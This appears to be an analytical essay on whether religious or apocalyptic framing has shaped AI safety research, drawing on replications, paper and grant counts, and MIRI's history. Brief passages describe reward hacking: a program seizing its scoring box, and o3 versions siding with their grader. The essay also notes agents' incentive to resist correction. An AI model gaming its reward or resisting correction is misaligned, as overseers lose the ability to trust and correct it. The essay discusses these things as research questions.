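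Karataş and Cutright (2023), in *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, tested for an effect of religious thought itself in eight experiments with 2,462 people. In one, according to Fuqua School of Business' *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI*, half of the participants wrote about what God meant to them. In another, people in a dental clinic's waiting room heard either religious or secular music. Participants then chose between human and AI recommendations on matters ranging from films to investment funds and dental treatment.

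Participants who were thinking about God were more willing to consider the AI's recommendation. Karataş and Cutright concluded that thinking about God makes people feel small and reminds them that humans make mistakes, so they rely less on human advice. They also tested whether people link God and AI because both are mysterious, but found no support for that idea. On their account, participants weren't treating AI as a god.

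The effect may not exist. Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024), in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, closely replicated the five online experiments and found no effect distinguishable from zero. *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists correlations of 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00 for the first four. A correlation of 0.03 would account for less than a thousandth of the variation in people's answers.

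Karataş and Cutright (2024), in *Reply to Moore et al*, argue that the result depends on whether participants follow the instruction to think about God and on what they already thought of AI. Either could be true, and Moore and colleagues didn't repeat the other three experiments. Still, other research on reminders of God gives reason for caution. Nine published studies had found that such reminders make people take more risks, but *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?* reports that two replications with 1,104 people found no such effect.

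Comparisons between more and less religious people give steadier results. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies of 695 Americans in total, in which people who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often (correlations of 0.31 and 0.33). A general habit of asking for moral advice, which the researchers measured with sources that were neither AI nor religious, accounted for most of the link in the first study and nearly half in the second. Belief in AI's moral authority accounted for a little over a fifth in each. These are survey correlations, so they can't establish causation.

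AI may also affect religious belief. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* reports that in an experiment with 1,400 people, reading about advances in AI temporarily weakened religious conviction.

None of this work is about fear of superintelligence. If Karataş and Cutright were right, religious thoughts would make people more willing to accept an AI's advice about a film or dental treatment. Critics would need evidence that such thoughts make people expect an AI to destroy or save the world, and that researchers change their work as a result.

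### "Cult" and "doomer"

Religious language could also distort priorities in the other direction, if calling a concern a cult stops people from listening to it. Such labels are common. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Washington Post* article in which critics said that claims about existential risk "sound closer to a religion than research". Hoes announced her results by contrasting present threats with "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* objects to that phrase, but notes that she evidently had no bias towards the answer she found.

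No published experiment seems to have tested whether such labels affect how people receive an argument. The only evidence is testimony, such as Naomi Saphra's remark that academics used to react to alignment researchers as if they were recruiting for a religion.

An inexpensive experiment could test whether apocalyptic or religious words change what people worry about. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes a suitable design, in which people answer questions about AI, read a packet that describes a system in either human-like or neutral terms, and answer again. A researcher could adapt it by giving everyone the same argument and changing only the description of its author, from "computer scientist" to "doomer" or "member of an AI cult".

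Half of the participants should get a sound argument and the other half one with a serious mistake in it. If the religious label lowers belief in both equally, it only makes people dismissive. If it mainly lowers belief in the mistaken argument, it makes people read more carefully, and critics would have some justification for using it. The test would be most informative with grant and conference reviewers, because their reactions affect what researchers can work on.

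## Has religious framing changed what alignment researchers work on?

If apocalyptic belief steers alignment researchers, it should affect how the field divides its people, papers and money. In July 2026 a LessWrong contributor published a dataset of 323 events in AI safety, the wider field that includes alignment research, from 2005 to June 2026. The events include papers, grants and the founding of organizations. Of the events from 2005–2013, 67 percent concerned foundations and strategy, such as philosophical work on risks to humanity's future and mathematical theories of ideal agents. By 2024–2026 that share had fallen to 6 percent, and about 60 percent of events concerned technical safety, which mostly means work on existing AI models.

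The first period contains only nine events, so 67 percent is six events. The last period has roughly ten times as many, and 6 percent of about 90 is five or six. The number of recorded events about foundations and strategy therefore hardly changed, and their share fell because other kinds of work grew so much. One person chose what to record and covered recent years in much more detail than early ones, so the counts partly reflect where that person looked.

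Conference papers follow the same pattern. *Whose Safety?* used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 0.5 percent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025. Among those safety papers, the share about agent foundations, the mathematical study of ideal agents, fell from 17.6 to 0.6 percent. Combined with the number of papers in each year, these percentages imply:

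- 2020: 6,946 × 0.005 × 0.176 ≈ 6 papers
- 2025: 20,160 × 0.064 × 0.006 ≈ 8 papers

Theorists often post their work on forums and never send it to a conference, so these counts may miss much of it. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* covers forum posts as well as papers, from December 2024 to November 2025. It sorts them into research agendas and lists the outputs of each. Adding up those lists, and leaving out the separate entries for individual companies, gives this division:

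| Kind of work | Listed outputs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping and controlling the behaviour of current models | 222 | 29% |
| Interpretability | 202 | 26% |
| Evaluations, including deliberate attacks on models | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | 65 | 8% |
| Several AI systems together, and whose values to follow | 62 | 8% |
| Using AI to supervise AI, and designs meant to be safe from the start | 38 | 5% |

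Agent foundations accounts for ten of the outputs under theory. Attacks on current models account for 57 of those under evaluations.

These figures are approximate. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and let the same work appear under more than one agenda. They left out policy and most work on misuse, and they admit that they mainly captured problems that someone can already write a paper about. A commenter whose own work appears in the review reported that three of its titles were made up, although the links were correct, and that a critique it listed didn't exist. Counting outputs also gives a short post the same weight as a two-year project. But theory would have to be about three times as large to match any of the three biggest categories, and mistakes of this kind are unlikely to account for such a large gap.

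Some of the questions that people first asked about superintelligence have survived in new forms, and someone who runs experiments on a chatbot may be working on one of them. The review's website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, matches current agendas to a list of "orthodox" alignment problems. It links 24 agendas to the problem that human values are hard to specify, and six to the problem that an agent with a goal has reason to resist correction. These matches are the reviewers' best guesses.

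### Who pays for the research?

The LessWrong dataset also lists 79 grants worth $763.6 million. Philanthropists gave about 54 percent of this money, governments about 44 percent, and a fund run by AI companies about 1 percent. Until 2020, most of the money came from Open Philanthropy. Governments overtook philanthropists around 2023. The largest government sum in the dataset is about $159 million, for the UK's AI Security Institute and the taskforce that preceded it.

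The largest share of the grants, $326.1 million, went to building the field through fellowships, funds and government programmes. Evaluations received about $96.7 million, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025. Interpretability received about $1 million.

Some of the government figures are announced budgets, which the agencies may not have spent in full. More importantly, the grants don't include what AI companies pay their own staff. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* estimates that more than 500 people, mostly at companies, work on "iterative alignment", which means adjusting a model's behaviour through further training. If each of them costs an assumed $500,000 a year, companies spend $250 million a year on this one activity, about a third of the total for all the grants in the dataset, which cover more than a decade.

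### Diamonds and a computer the size of Jupiter

MIRI's early research on ideal agents with unlimited computing power, which it made its main focus in 2013, best fits the critics' description. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein, sets out the main topics, including how an agent should model the world that contains it, how it should make decisions, and how it can assign probabilities to mathematical statements it lacks the time to prove. Another topic, Vingean reflection, is how an agent can trust a successor more intelligent than itself. The agent can't simulate everything the successor will do, because that would require it to be at least as powerful.

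MIRI (2015) explained its approach with a thought experiment. A programmer has a computer the size of Jupiter, along with robotic factories and laboratories, and one simple goal of making as much diamond as possible. She can define diamond exactly, as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. MIRI argued that even with that much computing power, nobody would know how to write a program that does this.

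A computer with unlimited processing power can solve a similar problem, in which an unbreakable box displays pictures with questions about them and scores each answer. The computer can treat every possible program, up to some length, as a hypothesis about how the box works. It discards those that conflict with its observations and gives more weight to the simpler ones that remain. It then chooses the answers these hypotheses predict will score best, without identifying what is in the pictures.

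This method fails for diamond because no box in nature gives out a score for it. The programmer could build one that awards points whenever its sensors detect diamond. But if the computer can break open the box, its highest-scoring plan is probably to do so and make it award the maximum forever. To pursue diamond itself, the program has to count the carbon atoms in its own model of the world, but it can't find them there because the hypotheses in the brute-force method are opaque.

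The program's model may also change. It may begin with atoms as the smallest objects and later learn that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. "Carbon atom" may then no longer appear in its model. A person who learns physics still knows what a diamond is, but nobody had worked out how to write a program that would keep its goal after such a change.

MIRI started with unlimited computation because of the history of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before and chess moves don't. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly by searching every possible continuation of the game. No real computer could finish that search, but Shannon's description made clear what a practical program had to approximate. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion by searching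 part of the tree and estimating the rest. MIRI concluded that anyone who can't solve a problem with unlimited computing power probably isn't ready to solve it with less.

MIRI used the Jupiter-sized computer to simplify the problem and wasn't predicting that anyone would build one. It wrote that the point was "not to run the resulting algorithms". Studying unlimited agents therefore doesn't show that researchers have forgotten that real machines have limits.

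However, beliefs about superintelligence did influence which problems MIRI chose. It looked for problems that people could work on right away, that ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve, and that had to be solved before anyone could safely hand them over to a machine. It also believed that trial and error wouldn't be enough for a superintelligent agent. Someone who expected only limited systems, and many chances to correct them, could accept the lesson from chess and still work on something else.

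The historical argument is also selective. MIRI cited Shannon on chess, Alan Turing on computation and Andrey Kolmogorov on probability, whose theories later proved useful. But practice sometimes comes first, as when engineers built steam engines for more than a century before anyone explained the limits on their efficiency. Language models are closer to steam engines, because engineers got them to hold conversations and write software without a theory of how to build a world-model that people can inspect.

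MIRI's questions have still turned out to be relevant to those models. A program that seizes the scoring box is an extreme version of what Højmark and colleagues measured when later versions of o3 increasingly sided with their grader. Researchers who try to find where a neural network represents a particular concept are asking a version of MIRI's question about carbon atoms, although they look for the answer in a finished model. This doesn't show that the theory was necessary, because people also discovered that programs exploit badly chosen rewards by watching simple programs do it.

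### What did the funder think?

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, which shared MIRI's concern about advanced AI, reviewed five of MIRI's recent results with four technical advisers, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, and eight outside academics. One staff member spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. The reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, though one paper stood out. They compared the total to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years.

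There was a strong consensus that MIRI's work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Open Philanthropy therefore gave MIRI $500,000, after considering $1.5 million a year for two years. MIRI had predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made real progress. If that is true, the work is hard for any outsider to judge.

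Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding MIRI at all offer the critics some support. It wrote that MIRI seemed to assign an unusually high probability to catastrophic accidents, and that having such people in the field was probably beneficial because they would look for ways that standard methods could fail. It also noted that MIRI's values were close to its own, particularly on effective altruism. A year later it gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*), or $1.25 million a year, nearly the amount it had earlier decided against.

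Open Philanthropy thus funded research whose usefulness it doubted, partly because of a pessimistic outlook and shared values. It was also unsure of its own judgment, and it credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem in detail when almost nobody else did. Supporting several approaches is also sensible when nobody knows which will work.

If research on ideal agents was a mistake, it took up the time of a few mathematicians and a modest part of one donor's budget. MIRI had three people on its research team in mid-2015 and spent $1.65 million that year. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, eight times its new grant to MIRI.

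### MIRI changes course

MIRI (2024) describes several changes of direction. Between 2017 and 2020 it moved its main effort from agent foundations to engineering projects. In December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that this push had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. It now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

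MIRI gave two reasons for this. It thought the alignment field was very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, and it had found the public and politicians more receptive than it expected after the release of ChatGPT. Yudkowsky and Soares went further, saying humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence and should first find ways to make people smarter.

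Lisa Thiergart, a colleague at MIRI, disagreed. She wrote that research remained MIRI's main strength in the medium to long term. She wanted more experiments and more work on safety standards, aimed at scientific advisers and decision-makers in laboratories.

Belief in a coming catastrophe clearly affected what MIRI did in 2024, but it led MIRI away from research on idealized agents. An organization can keep such a belief, whether or not it counts as prophecy, and drop the research the belief once seemed to require. Critics could reply that MIRI's campaign to stop AI is now the distortion, but that dispute is about politics, and the people who stayed in research mostly work on other things.

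### What the field may neglect

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks the field has made a different mistake. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, he complained of "unconditional anthropomorphism", the unexamined assumption that any sufficiently capable problem-solving system will resemble an animal. Evolution shaped animals as single bodies that each act from one point of view and must survive to reproduce. AI systems don't have that history, so they could resemble animals but don't have to. Drexler adds that even the "rational agent" of economics and computer science began as an idealized human.

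If he is right, researchers have spent too much effort on controlling a single agent with its own goals, and too little on ways to organize intelligence without ever producing such an agent. For example, a company could have one system propose designs for a bridge, another test them and a third estimate the cost. Each system would stop when its task was done, and none would need a lasting aim.

The 2025 research partly supports him. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists only two outputs on "Scientist AI", a proposal for systems that model the world without acting in it, and five on systems that would provide quantitative guarantees of safety. These seven make up less than 1 percent of the total. The 62 outputs on multiple systems and on whose values to follow are a little closer to his concerns, but most of them are still about agents.

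Drexler blames anthropomorphism for the focus on agents, and people can imagine machines as animals without any religious influence. Religious framing could make the habit worse, since a god is also a single being with a will, but he doesn't argue that. A simpler reason to study agents is that companies now sell them. Drexler's critics are right that the market is building agents, though he could answer that companies might have chosen differently if researchers had developed safer alternatives earlier.

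The way the field defines itself may also cause neglect. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) start from what they call the Safety Conception, under which a project is AI safety research if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Many researchers would accept this definition when asked. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that in practice the field often describes its goal more narrowly, as preventing catastrophes from future systems, or treats safety as a branch of engineering, which makes bias, privacy breaches and misinformation seem marginal.

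These boundaries matter because they influence what researchers read, whom they work with, which projects get funded and whom governments consult. A student who wants to make AI safe may never consider studying an unfair benefits system, even though nobody has told her it is unimportant. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want people to judge every project by how much harm it could prevent. That is a good principle for dividing money, but it doesn't mean that one field should cover everything. Engineers who prevent fires and scientists who prevent food poisoning both reduce harm, and nobody minds that they work separately.

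The choice of definition also affects how neglected a topic appears. *Whose Safety?* reports that only 11 percent of safety papers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers, and that only eight of 2,182 safety papers mention race. But it assigned each paper to a single main field and defined ethics as research on harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. A paper about a racist hiring program would usually count as ethics, so some of the difference results from how the papers were sorted.

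*Brainrot* (2026) uses a broader definition and finds almost the reverse. The number of safety papers in the AI literature it examines rose from about 600 in 2022 to more than 2,000 in 2025. The leading topics remained information hazards, such as leaks of private data, and discrimination and hate speech. Whether AI safety ignores discrimination therefore depends on which of these definitions is used.

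*Brainrot* also identifies a gap that remains under any definition. Only ten of about 18,000 papers in 2025 concerned threats to cognitive and mental health, such as addiction to AI or loss of skills from relying on it. In the proceedings of the leading conferences, it found two papers on addiction and none on loss of skills. Yet becoming dependent on AI for thinking was the second most common fear in the YouGov survey of Americans.

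Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked for problems shared by AI ethics and AI safety. They collected 1,770 ethics papers from two conferences and 1,780 safety papers, partly from an earlier collection and partly from laboratories and researchers known for safety work. One author then read the titles and abstracts and assigned each paper to up to three kinds of risk.

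Some problems appeared almost entirely in one field's papers. Ethics papers covered software that manages workers and the difficulty of appealing against automated decisions, while safety papers covered outsiders tampering with AI agents' reward signals and systems that repeatedly improve themselves. But the most common risks in the safety papers were fairly ordinary, such as poor modelling choices, models that fit one dataset too closely, and unreliable tests.

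Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found seven problems that both fields study:

- systems whose workings nobody can explain
- badly specified requirements
- unreliable tests and results that others can't reproduce
- weak governance
- secrecy about training data
- systems that fail when conditions change
- malicious use

Ethics and safety researchers often approach these problems differently. An ethics researcher may want an explanation that helps someone challenge a loan refusal, while a safety researcher may want to know which parts of a network produced it. A method that reveals the true cause would help both.

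They also found that the language of the two fields has become more similar over time, mostly because safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers. If apocalyptic belief were pulling safety research away from ordinary problems, we would expect safety papers to move further from ethics papers. The evidence is limited because they compared only titles and abstracts and left out blog posts, where more speculative work often appears. They also warn that researchers who write with AI tools may simply have begun to sound alike. The co-authorship study by Roytburg and Miller suggests that similar topics haven't yet led to much joint work.

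### Did topics follow beliefs or models?

If researchers chose topics based on their beliefs, their research should have become more apocalyptic as the fear of catastrophe grew. If they mainly study whatever systems they have, topics should change when new models arrive. The data on topics and model release dates are reasonably good, but the data on what researchers believed from year to year are much poorer.

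The timing suggests that advances in models influenced what researchers work on more than religious framing did. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) finds that publications on AI safety have grown since 2016, and suggests that the spread of deep learning is part of the reason. Interpretability is a clearer case. By the LessWrong compiler's count of preprints, papers on it doubled from about 34 in 2020 to 69 in 2021, before ChatGPT and the public alarm of 2023, and reached 657 in 2025. Researchers had neural networks to examine, and an influential series of papers in 2020 had shown them how to begin.

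As surveyed researchers came to expect human-level AI sooner and MIRI became more pessimistic, the share of alignment work on ideal agents kept falling. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that apocalyptic belief leads researchers to study imaginary godlike AIs.

But new models also change what researchers believe. The release of ChatGPT gave researchers something new to study and also frightened some of them into joining the field. MIRI says that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made some of its staff more pessimistic. Belief may therefore explain how many people study AI safety, even if models explain what they work on. This fits the conference figures, in which total papers roughly tripled between 2020 and 2025 while safety papers rose from about 35 to about 1,290. Everyone in machine learning had access to better models, so the models alone don't explain why so many more people chose to study safety.

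Newcomers also make the trend harder to interpret. If the original theorists kept their beliefs and topics while hundreds of less apocalyptic engineers joined them, the averages would change without anybody changing their mind. The nearly constant number of papers on agent foundations suggests that something like this may have happened. To find out, someone would need to follow individual researchers over several years.

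### Money, products and convenience

There are more data on incentives, and incentives explain much of what researchers now work on. Grants are the weakest of these incentives. Interpretability is not a rare topic, even though it received very little grant money. Evaluations received almost all of their recorded grants in 2024 and 2025, after researchers had founded organizations to do the work. In both cases, funders seem to have followed the research. They may have had more influence on who entered the field, since about 43 percent of grant money went to building it.

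Commercial aims explain more about what alignment researchers work on than religious framing does. A company can't sell a chatbot that ignores instructions or insults customers, so it has good reason to pay for iterative alignment whether or not its managers fear extinction. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, began partly as a safety technique. The number of papers on it and closely related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, as the technique became a standard way to make commercial models useful.

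*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares papers on generative AI from companies and universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Safety and reliability made up about 20 percent of the companies' papers (255 of 1,272) and 14 percent of the universities' (438 of 3,140). The companies concentrated on alignment and testing models, and gave low priority to policy and to risks that appear after release. Companies have a commercial reason to neglect those risks, since research on how their products harm customers may hurt sales. Apocalyptic belief might also lead to this neglect, but less directly. The counts can't establish which motive mattered, and they leave out any unpublished company research.

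Convenience may matter as much as money. *Whose Safety?* found that 94 percent of safety papers rely on automated metrics. A researcher can attack a model thousands of times a day and let a program count the successes. To find out whether an AI assistant makes junior doctors worse at diagnosis, she would have to persuade a hospital to take part and follow doctors for months, with and without the assistant.

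If apocalyptic belief set research priorities, researchers would favour theories of superintelligence and ignore the loss of human skills. Researchers who want quick, measurable results would avoid both topics, because no superintelligence exists to measure and loss of skills takes a long time to observe. Both topics are rare in the 2025 counts, which fits a preference for quick, measurable results better, though belief could still contribute to the neglect of everyday harms.

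### Do stronger believers choose different problems?

The most direct evidence would come from comparing researchers who differ in their beliefs but have similar training and jobs. The closest available comparison is between MIRI and the advisers who reviewed its work in 2016. Both took the danger from AI seriously. MIRI considered catastrophe much more likely than was usual in the field, and it studied ideal agents. Most of the advisers thought that solving the problems MIRI worked on wouldn't be crucial to reducing the danger.

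This fits the critics' prediction, but it is a single case with several possible explanations. MIRI chose its researchers for their skill in mathematics and computer science, and mathematicians tend to like problems they can state precisely. MIRI and the advisers also disagreed about technology. The advisers were considering a future in which deep learning led to powerful AI within 20 years, whereas MIRI wanted results that would apply to any design. Someone could share MIRI's view of the technology without its pessimism and still choose the same problems.

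No published study seems to have linked individual researchers' beliefs to their topics. Researchers could do this without much difficulty by asking several hundred authors how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, how soon they expect superintelligence, and whether they think about it in religious terms, then comparing the answers with what each author publishes. They should compare people who have the same kind of employer and entered the field at about the same time, because companies assign work regardless of what their staff believe.

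The effect of religious framing would need to be analyzed separately from the effect of risk estimates. Two researchers might both put the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent, one after reading experiments and the other because she sees AI as a coming judgment on humanity. If they choose the same problems, the estimate probably explains the choice and the religious framing adds nothing. If the second researcher more often chooses problems that only an all-powerful AI would pose, critics would have their first direct evidence that the framing itself affects research.
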